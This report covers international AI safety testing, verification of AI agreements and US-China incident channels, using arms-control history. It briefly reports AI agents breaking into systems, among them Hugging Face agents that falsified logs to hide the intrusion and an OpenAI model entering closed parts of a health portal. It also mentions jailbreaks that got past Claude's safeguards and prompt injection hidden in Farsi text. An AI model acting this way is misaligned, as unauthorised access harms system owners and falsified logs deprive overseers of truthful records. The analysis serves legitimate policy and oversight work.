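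A high score didn't always mean that a model was safe. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspect that it was worse at following malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text, since it often failed to operate the Farsi tools at all. They expect it to become less safe in Farsi as its abilities improve.

For the hacking tests, the three teams first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts at each challenge, and then varied one setting at a time. The choice of challenge set affected the results most. At baseline, the models solved 57% and 68% of the challenges in one set but about 8% and 11% in the other. Doubling the amount of text a model could use made almost no difference.

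Raising the temperature lowered Model E's success rate but hardly affected Model F's. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Model F had other settings that restricted it to likely words at any temperature. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing recommendations, which looks like a mistake, since their detailed results consistently show Model E declining. Even a careful joint report can therefore mislead readers, which is a good reason to share the underlying data.

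Ordinary mistakes also affected the scores. The instructions for one challenge gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable models might have worked around these faults, but a government could still underestimate a dangerous model if its testers set up the computer badly.

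### American and British tests before release

The network's exercises used models that were already available, but in late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before their release, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with older ones. The American testers found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best older model solved 35%. They also got past Claude's safeguards in most of their attempts using publicly known jailbreaks.

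These tests require much more from the developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that government testers are more effective when they have deeper access to the company's systems. It also credits the two institutes with improving how Anthropic monitors models and judges evidence about risk. Anthropic benefits from presenting the work as a success, but it would have had little reason to recommend deeper access if the testers had found nothing useful.

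The United States has since expanded this testing at home. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, with experts from across the American government.

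Allied testers can't automatically join that work. A British expert would need the right security clearance, the American government's consent and probably the company's consent. The allies could still run separate tests and compare their conclusions, but only if the company gives both institutes the model.

### What allies could see of Mythos

Allies had unequal access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos. The British institute tested an early version and published its results in April 2026. The model was the first to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

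Germany's cybersecurity agency gained some insight into how Anthropic's model worked through conversations with the company but didn't get to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission wouldn't say whether its AI Office had access. By early June Anthropic had reportedly offered the EU access, but later that month the American government suspended all foreign access.

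Access to the newer Mythos 5 resumed on 30 June only for approved American government bodies and members of Project Glasswing, an industry group formed by Anthropic, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Delegates at the network's Seoul meeting asked for earlier access to relevant American government information before Washington took similar action again, Yoo (2026) reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. This modest request would give them time to prepare but no right to keep testing.

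Access was still uncertain after the suspension ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. These accounts rest on press reports, and the companies may have changed their plans since.

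An American company can get much of the government expertise it wants on national security from CAISI, so it has less reason to send an unreleased model abroad and accept the extra risk of a leak. An allied institute is in a stronger position if it offers something CAISI can't, such as a test that nobody else has built.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that excluding allied institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. The pilot supports this, because three teams found an error that Singapore might have missed alone. Supervised access would keep most of this benefit while limiting the risk of a leak.

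### Why testing has gone furthest, and where it stops

Joint testing is the most developed form of technical cooperation on AI because the institutes began with material that was safe to share. They did not have to negotiate access to Llama or keep school mathematics questions secret. Each member could also contribute something useful, even if its country had no leading AI company. For example, Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and Canada supplied Farsi speakers. The network did well if judged by what its members shared with each other: code, logs, translations and detailed judgements of answers.

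The same choices limit what the network can tell a government about the most dangerous systems. None of its three exercises tested an unreleased model or knowledge of biological weapons. The network can't require a member to take part or a company to provide a model. Even the American framework for testing models' hacking skills is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. If a company refuses, testers have to wait for the public release, when attackers may have access too.

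A legal duty to submit models for testing would solve part of this problem, but a country can enforce it only against companies that operate or sell there. Britain could require testing before a developer sells a model to British customers, but that would have little effect on a model offered only to a few approved American organisations.

### Could rivals use the same methods?

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices with China could start with the methods of the 2024 pilot. American and Chinese testers could choose one open-weight model from each country, agree on public tasks and settings, and run the tests separately. Since both sides would have the same weights, either could repeat the other's test and fairly easily expose a false score. If a model is unreleased and only one side can run it, the other side could not check the scores this way.

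Governments can test a rival's open-weight models without its help. The British AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking skills similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Cooperation would help countries explain why their results differ and let native speakers check the scoring. In the second exercise, the judge model disagreed with human reviewers on 10.6% of answers in Mandarin, so Chinese reviewers could help American testers score those answers.

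The main danger would be giving away elicitation techniques. The partners could avoid this by agreeing to use only plain instructions, but the test scores would then understate what the models can do. That is acceptable if the aim is to learn to work together, but not if the scores will be used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Another problem is that American companies would worry about Chinese testers copying their closed models. A tester sends a model thousands of questions and keeps the answers, and a company could train its own model on those answers. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models this way, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless.

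The two countries' testers also have different powers. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and some public services need a security assessment before launch, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express. American testers depend more on agreements with companies. Chinese officials might therefore be able to promise access that American officials can't. Chinese officials also have reason to be wary of CAISI, because its agreements are partly meant to inform the American government about international competition in AI.

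China has its own AI safety institute, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes, but it isn't a member of the network, so a first exercise would probably have to be bilateral. Testing whether agents leak private information in English and Mandarin would be useful without helping anyone build a weapon. The partners should agree beforehand to exchange code and a sample of logs if their scores differ by more than chance would explain. If either side refuses to do this for a harmless test on a public model, the two aren't ready to compare results on hacking.

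## Checking a partner's claims without seeing its secrets

When only one country has a model's weights, or the data centre where a company trained them, its partner can't rerun a test to catch a false claim. The partner must either believe the claim or ask to inspect, and an inspection may expose far more than it needs to know. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for a century, and Coe and Vaynman use a formal model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) to work out when the problem prevents a deal.

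### How open is open enough?

In the model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to stop it. The second state can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, but both would save money by agreeing that the first won't arm. Monitoring must be good enough to deter secret cheating, but it must not reveal so much about the inspected state's weaknesses that the other side would rather exploit them than keep the deal.

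If satellites and spies are enough to catch cheating, the states don't need inspections. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating.

The first of these limits comes from the cheater's calculation. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons project succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches it if it doesn't. Let k be the project's cost and G what success would gain, compared with being caught. S is the value that the deal saves both sides, which is also the most the other state can offer as a reward for complying. If the near future counts as much as the present, cheating doesn't pay when

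[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 5, G = 30 and k = 0.7, monitoring must catch at least 40% of attempts. If G rises to 40, the minimum rises to 62%, so inspections have to be closer when a secret success would change the balance of power more.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle is therefore what else inspectors learn, which the designer of an inspection system can limit.

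Suppose that a country promises not to train models above a certain size, and that a forbidden training run would leave a trace in one of a data centre's records. Inspectors who open a random 40% of the records have a 40% chance of finding the trace, which is the lowest chance their government will accept. The host will open only 30%, because each record also reveals information about the data centre's customers and network security, so the two sides can't agree. Suppose engineers then find a way to hide the customers' names while still showing inspectors the facts they need, so that each record reveals only three-fifths as much sensitive information. The host can now open 50% of the records for the same total exposure, and both sides can accept any figure from 40% to 50%.

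Inspectors can also settle for finding just one trace of a forbidden run. If the run can't avoid leaving traces in ten records, opening a random 5% of all records gives a 40% chance of finding at least one. It is reasonable to hope that a large training run would leave that many traces, because it lasts for weeks and uses thousands of chips. But both calculations assume that the host has handed over a complete set of records. If a country trains a forbidden model in a second, undeclared building, inspections of the first won't detect it.

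### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq is the clearest of the historical cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mostly protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

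Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain didn't want inspectors because they might reveal that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

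The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a better inspection method can rescue a deal. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections on their own soil either. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor at the exit showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

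The arms races in these three settings make up almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly matters, but it is harder to say how often it was decisive. Officials who dislike an agreement can always say that inspections would help the enemy. In the 1980s, the Soviet leadership decided that its own generals had been doing roughly this to hide waste and incompetence. It also came to see inspections as less dangerous partly because politics had changed. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, therefore asks why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce an agreement.

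Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state complies. Both states would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out the other side's spies. Iraq had good reason not to trust the United Nations inspectors after the CIA infiltrated them.

### Evidence that would expose its source

Sometimes a government knows that a partner has cheated but won't say so, because the evidence would reveal how it found out. Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. Their 2020 book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, gives an example from the war in Bosnia. Germany released aerial photographs of mass graves, and Serbian forces went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. In 1978, by contrast, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme but kept them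 to itself.

Carnegie and Carson point out that a government that publishes its conclusion without the evidence often fails to convince others, because the accuser usually has an interest in the outcome and others cannot check the claim. The American accusation that Chinese companies copied American models has the same problem.

Their remedy is an international body that can keep secrets. It receives the evidence privately, has its own experts compare it with other sources, and publishes its conclusion without the sensitive details. Nearly half of the international organisations they surveyed have some procedure for confidential information. Protection doesn't have to be perfect. One official told them that member states expect a few countries known for hacking to get into his organisation's systems, but still use those systems because most other countries can't get in.

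The International Atomic Energy Agency is the most relevant test case. For decades it mainly checked what governments declared about themselves, so it missed Iraq's secret programme. In December 1991 its head, Hans Blix, proposed a new office to compile information from intelligence agencies and other sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*. Carnegie and Carson (2019) find in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that as the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Tips from the United States let inspectors insist on visiting more sites in Iran.

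These findings support the theory, but the reforms coincided with the end of the Cold War and the shock of discovering Iraq's nuclear programme. Either could have made governments more willing to share and more determined to stop nuclear weapons spreading. The theory's claim about sharing is the more convincing, since governments have an obvious reason not to share with a body that leaks.

The arrangement weakens public accountability. The countries that supply the tips help decide who gets investigated. The United States supplies the most, and a review of the book in Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021) reports that the agency came to scrutinize Iran more and American partners such as Pakistan less. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, complained that specialists had spent a decade changing the agency's inspection system without explaining the changes, even to its member states.

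An accused country may also be unable to answer evidence it can't see. Arms Control Law's *More Gold from Blix on the IAEA's use of Information* (2013) reproduces a news report on the intelligence about Iran's nuclear work. Mohamed ElBaradei, who succeeded Hans Blix as head of the IAEA, wrote that he hadn't published this intelligence because the agency couldn't authenticate it. Under the next director, the IAEA called it credible and published an overview in 2011. Blix, by then retired, thought the suppliers might be exaggerating and warned against accepting information without its sources. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors but considers it critical to verification.

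A body that received tips about secret AI training could reduce these problems by publishing each year how many tips it received, how many countries they came from, and how many proved correct. It could also refuse to accuse anyone on a single government's evidence. Neither rule would expose a source, unless there were so few tips that a country could guess which one concerned it.

### Confirming a warhead with a green light

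An inspector can also confirm a claim about a secret object without learning the secret. In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could check that another country was dismantling a warhead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits Britain from helping others build nuclear weapons, and Norway from seeking such help, so the inspectors weren't allowed to see anything they could learn warhead design from.

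The two countries developed an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer. They had to solve a series of problems to develop it.

1. **Choose a question with a short answer.** Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A full record of them could reveal details of a warhead's materials and design, so the barrier was to report only whether plutonium was present with the mix of isotopes typical of weapons. A green light meant yes and a red light meant no.
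2. **Design the device together.** The host fears that the device will store or transmit secrets. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green every time. British and Norwegian engineers therefore built it jointly from simple, cheap parts whose functions both sides could understand.
3. **Check a twin.** After the measurement, the inspectors can't take the device home, because it may still contain secret data. The usual answer is to build several identical units. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take others away to dismantle.
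4. **Test it on known material.** The inspectors first need to see a green light for a source that should produce one and a red light for a source that shouldn't.
5. **Follow the object.** Seals, tags and cameras then have to show that the container that passed the test is the one that goes to be dismantled.

Choosing units at random works well in theory. Suppose the inspectors use one of ten units, take three others home to dismantle, and always recognise a rigged unit when they dismantle it. A host that rigs one unit has a 10% chance that the inspectors use it. The host's best plan is to rig two, which gives it a 13% chance of getting a false green light without being caught. If it rigs more, the inspectors become too likely to dismantle a rigged one.

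Britain and Norway tried out their procedures in Norway in June 2009. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors, so no real secrets were at risk. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, which made the exercise a better test of whether people could follow the procedures than of whether the device could recognise a warhead. The Norwegians also learned what it is like to protect a secret from visitors, which seems an easy way to make inspectors more reasonable.

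The most serious problem remained unsolved. A green light shows only that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, so a host could put some in a dummy and keep the real warhead elsewhere. Inspectors would need other evidence that the first object was genuine, such as having collected it themselves from a missile on active duty. The method also doesn't work well for highly enriched uranium, whose gamma rays are weak and easy to block.

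The other difficulty was trusting the electronics. A modern chip has far too many components for inspectors to examine one by one, and its maker could have hidden a function in it. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, then both at Princeton, later built a barrier using a 1970s processor of the type found in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, and its designers had no reason to hide a function that would sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. An AI chip can have 80 billion transistors, and a processor as simple as the Apple II's is far too slow to train a large model.

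### Four ways to check a claim about AI

Bucknall and colleagues rated verification as one of the safer areas for rivals to research together, though most of the methods are still immature. The fullest plan is probably *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. It describes six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to get past all six, but Baker and his colleagues say engineers still have to build or stress-test many of the devices.

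| What the partner wants to confirm, or how | Readiness | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing a site could have done | Usable now as a rough upper limit | Number of chips, and when they are busy |
| What the computing was for | Research | Size and design of models, and customers' activity |
| Which model the testers examined | Usable for open-weight models; prototypes for closed ones | Almost nothing from a fingerprint, more from repeated runs |
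| Testing at a neutral site | Possible with existing equipment, but rivals have little practice | The weights, if security fails |
| Reports from protected chips | On sale, but not secure against an owner who attacks them | Location and use of chips, and anything that a backdoor can reach |

**Computing use** is the easiest to estimate. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 30 days. Together they perform about 10²⁵ operations. A partner that knows the number of chips and can read the electricity meter can calculate the maximum number of operations the site could have performed. That is enough to show that a small site didn't train a very large model.

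A large site is harder to check because it may be training a new model or answering millions of customers' questions with an old one. The two jobs produce different traffic between chips, so a device on the cables could help tell them apart. A developer could also save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick one interval at random, repeat that part of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and see whether the result matches. This is much more convincing than measuring traffic, but the trusted computer has to hold the weights and some of the training data, so it should report only "match" or "no match", like the warhead barrier. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest result may not match exactly, and the partners must agree in advance how large a difference to accept.

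False alarms matter more here than in the formal model, which leaves them out for simplicity. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest intervals and inspectors rerun 100 honest intervals, the chance of at least one false accusation is 63%. The partners should agree to repeat a failed check before anyone complains to a minister.

**The identity of a model** matters because a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a different one. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, can prevent the simplest form of this substitution. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash completely, and publishing the hash reveals practically nothing about the model. American and Chinese testers could already compare hashes of open-weight models today.

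With a closed model, the testers also need proof that the computer answering their questions is running the weights with that fingerprint. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by researchers at the University of Cambridge, describes a prototype that runs tests in a sealed-off part of a processor. The developer doesn't see the test questions and the testers don't see the weights, but both receive a signed record of which model took which test. The prototype used a version of Llama 3.1 much smaller than today's leading models.

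Testers could instead regenerate some of the answers themselves. *DiFR* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, compares a provider's output with what a trusted copy of the model produces from the same random starting number. In their experiments, about 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text, were enough to detect that a provider had secretly compressed the model to save money. The drawback is that someone has to hold the trusted copy.

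Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would leak the least. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That speed is acceptable for an occasional check on a small model but far too slow for checking every answer from a large one.

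None of these methods confirms how a company uses a model afterwards. The company can leave the weights unchanged but alter the instructions, remove a filter or connect the model to new tools, any of which could make it more dangerous. The fingerprint should therefore cover the whole system the testers examined, and the company should have to report changes to that system.

**A neutral test site** would be a secure room, perhaps in a third country, with computers that both countries have inspected. The developer would bring the model, the testers would bring their questions, and only the agreed results would leave the room. As with the warhead barrier, nobody should take the equipment home. The partners could destroy the storage drives in front of both teams.

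This method needs less new technology than the others, and it suits tests of dangerous skills, where both sides have something to hide. Its weakness is that one theft gives away the whole model, while a careless look at a warhead container gives away only part of a design. Neither an American nor a Chinese company would be likely to bring its newest weights to a building that the other country's engineers had helped to equip. Allies could use such a site sooner than rivals, who could start with an older model that is already close to what anyone can download.

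**Protected hardware** would let a chip produce evidence of how it is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, proposes monitoring an AI chip with a separate processor and putting both in an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without sending anyone the data. Some chips already have simpler features, including sealed-off areas and signed reports of what software they run.

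These features work against an outside hacker or a prying cloud company, but they are less reliable against a government that owns the chips and has months to attack them. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads a protected server's memory traffic using equipment that costs less than $1,000, far less than a government could spend. They extracted the secret keys that sign the server's reports, which let them forge a genuine-looking report.

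The country being checked has the opposite worry, that the device checking it may contain hidden functions. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. Chinese officials who suspect an ordinary commercial chip are unlikely to accept one that an American company has built to report on them. Britain and Norway dealt with this worry by designing their device together and keeping it simple. For AI, the closest equivalent is probably a small monitor outside the chip, built from parts that both countries can buy and take apart.

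Rivals could begin by trying to break such a monitor. American and Chinese engineers would attach copies of it to a small cluster, train a model on public data, and take turns as host and inspector. The host would try to hide an extra training run, and the inspectors would try to learn more than the agreed answer. Each successful attempt would show them what to fix while no government relied on the device and neither team had a secret on the machines.

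## Setting up a channel to warn of AI incidents

Partners can spend months agreeing on how to test a model or check a claim. But a warning that an AI agent has broken into a foreign hospital is useful only if it arrives within hours, so governments need to settle the rules for an incident channel before anything goes wrong. They face seven decisions, roughly in this order:

1. what counts as an incident
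2. who must report it to the government at home
3. who sends the warning abroad, and who receives it
4. how quickly it must arrive
5. what format it takes
6. what the sender may leave out
7. what the receiver may do with it

If the definition of an incident is vague, a company can't tell what to report and a duty officer can't tell whom to wake.

### Four nuclear precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union made three agreements of this kind during the Cold War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) oversees another that is open to all countries.

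| Decision | Hotline, 1963 | Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any emergency, as the leaders judge it | A possible accidental detonation, or a strange object on warning systems, if it could start a nuclear war | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | Events listed in treaties, mainly missile launches and changes to arsenals |
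| Who reports at home | No rule | No rule, but the armed forces would know first | Left to national law, usually the plant's operator | No rule, but mostly the armed forces |
| Who sends and receives | Heads of government | The two governments, using the hotline if urgent | National contact points and the IAEA | Duty officers in Washington and Moscow |
| How fast | No deadline | Immediately | "Forthwith" | Each treaty sets deadlines |
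| Format | Free text in the sender's language | None | A list of facts, such as time, place and likely cause | Fixed forms |
| What the sender may omit | Anything | Weapon designs | Nuclear weapons accidents, which are voluntary | Whatever the form doesn't ask for |
| What the receiver may do | No rule | No rule | Anything, unless the sender marks it confidential | Depends on the treaty |

The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Both sides chose teleprinters over telephones because interpreters make mistakes and people speak hastily. They encrypted the messages with a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy, so neither had to reveal its own ciphers. Operators tested the line every hour.

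American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought its Arab neighbours. They exchanged about 20 messages in six days. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain the flights to the Soviet premier, so that Soviet forces nearby wouldn't mistake them for an attack on Egypt. The hotline was much less useful in December 1979, when President Jimmy Carter used it to protest about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

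The 1971 agreement left a lot of room for judgement about when to notify the other side. In November 1979 test data got into American warning computers and made them show a Soviet missile attack. American officials recognised the error within minutes and could argue that it had never created a risk of war and that they therefore had no duty to notify anyone. Brezhnev complained to Carter a few days later, after newspapers had reported the alarm. In October 1986, by contrast, Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan within about a day that a Soviet missile submarine had caught fire near Bermuda, and assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

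Gorbachev may have been quicker because of the Chernobyl disaster that April. Soviet authorities had taken about 68 hours to announce the accident, and by then workers at a Swedish power station had already detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention five months after the explosion. Japan reported on the Fukushima plant to the IAEA on the day of the 2011 earthquake, but the convention didn't work in 2017, when monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there, and no government gave notice. An obligation to report an incident is hard to enforce when outsiders can't prove its source, which will often be true of a cyberattack by AI agents.

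The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers have handled by far the most messages. They opened in 1988, staffed day and night, and by February 2023 had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START treaty alone. Nearly all were routine, which kept the staff in practice. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents as well. The best-known cyber message was sent in October 2016, when the United States warned Russia to stop interfering in its presidential election. Because that message protested a deliberate operation, it is weak evidence of how well the centers would handle a software accident.

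A message can also reach the right government but not the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for the first time, as far as anyone knows.

The hotline suited a few crises that leaders had to manage themselves. AI incidents will probably be more frequent and more technical, so the risk reduction centres are a better model for the daily work, with a hotline in reserve.

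### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments each described their September 2026 channel in one sentence, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel", which the White House said was for "SI incidents" (short for super intelligence) and the Chinese State Council said was for "AI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), the first report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to "AI-related incidents", which could also include a person using AI to commit a crime.

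These differences are probably harmless. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* But someone still has to define "superintelligence", because no existing system is one in the usual sense.

The American side seems to have arrived with a narrower idea. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. The White House fact sheet didn't include that limit or any other definition. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's statement was one page long and "light on details".

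Since then the two governments have settled little in public. Bessent said in his 10 November speech that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that each government would warn of incidents involving its own models. If so, the developer's government has to send the warning, which answers half of the third question. The other half is who would staff the channel. That was still open a week after the speech, along with the threshold for an alert and what either side should do after one.

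The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November doesn't appear to have filled these gaps. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what that would mean, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech iDNES.cz report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent listed the summit's results on television the next day, and The Straits Times' account of the interview doesn't mention the channel.

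| Decision | Publicly settled by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| What counts | No, except that incidents should be "serious" |
| Who reports at home | No |
| Who sends and receives | The government whose models are involved sends; no named office |
| How fast | Promptly, with no deadline |
| Format | No |
| What the sender may omit | No |
| What the receiver may do | No |

The US and Chinese governments may have agreed on more in private. They disagree about what the channel might grow into. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global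 governance*. A bilateral channel can work despite this disagreement, but adding a third country later may be hard.

### Companies have to report first

A government has to know about an AI incident to warn others of it. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

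Existing laws provide only part of such a channel. California has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These include a loss of control that injures somebody, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly enters a foreign website might not qualify. The reports also go to a state emergency office, which may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to.

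Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 set shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure must report significant network incidents within an hour, and most other operators within four hours. But this duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a computer in Brazil, the victim would be outside China, and the developer might not have to report the break-in under these rules.

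A domestic rule that supports an international channel should require developers to report incidents that meet a simple test, such as whether their model got into a system without the owner's permission. Companies will report more readily if reporting doesn't automatically lead to punishment. In American aviation, pilots send reports of their own mistakes to NASA, the space agency, which removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI version should protect companies that report promptly, but not excuse negligence that caused a serious accident.

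### Three triggers applied to the incidents of 2026

Experts have suggested different thresholds for a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Unauthorised access to a government system would be a threshold between these two.

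Four cases from 2026 show how much the choice matters.

- **Hugging Face.** Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into this American platform for sharing AI models during an exercise, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, VOA reports.
- **Medicare.** During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics portal that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached records about individual patients, according to EconoTimes.
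- **Anthropic's tests.** Models from Anthropic broke into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).
- **Google's tests.** Google models also got into companies' systems during testing.

Suppose that the United States had an incident agreement with every country where a victim's computers were located.

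| Case | Any unauthorised access abroad | Access to a government system abroad | Serious physical or economic harm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Only if the agents reached computers or accounts outside the United States | No | No, on what is publicly known |
| Medicare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Only if a victim was abroad | No | No, on what is publicly known |
| Google's tests | Only if a victim was abroad | No | No, on what is publicly known |
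| Cases notified | 1 to 4 | 1 | 0 |

The harm trigger would have produced no warnings. It would limit the number of messages on the channel, but a warning sent after a hospital has shut down is too late to prevent the harm. It would also discard the information in near misses. An agent that gets into a health portal and leaves the patient records alone may have done no damage only because its task didn't require any.

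The access trigger could instead produce too many warnings. Suppose ten developers each have two intrusions abroad every month, and each intrusion prompts a warning. If only three of the year's 240 warnings were serious, an official could easily overlook them. Negotiators would also have to decide whether "abroad" refers to the location of the company, the computer or the account holder. Hugging Face, for example, is an American company, but people in many countries keep models and data there.

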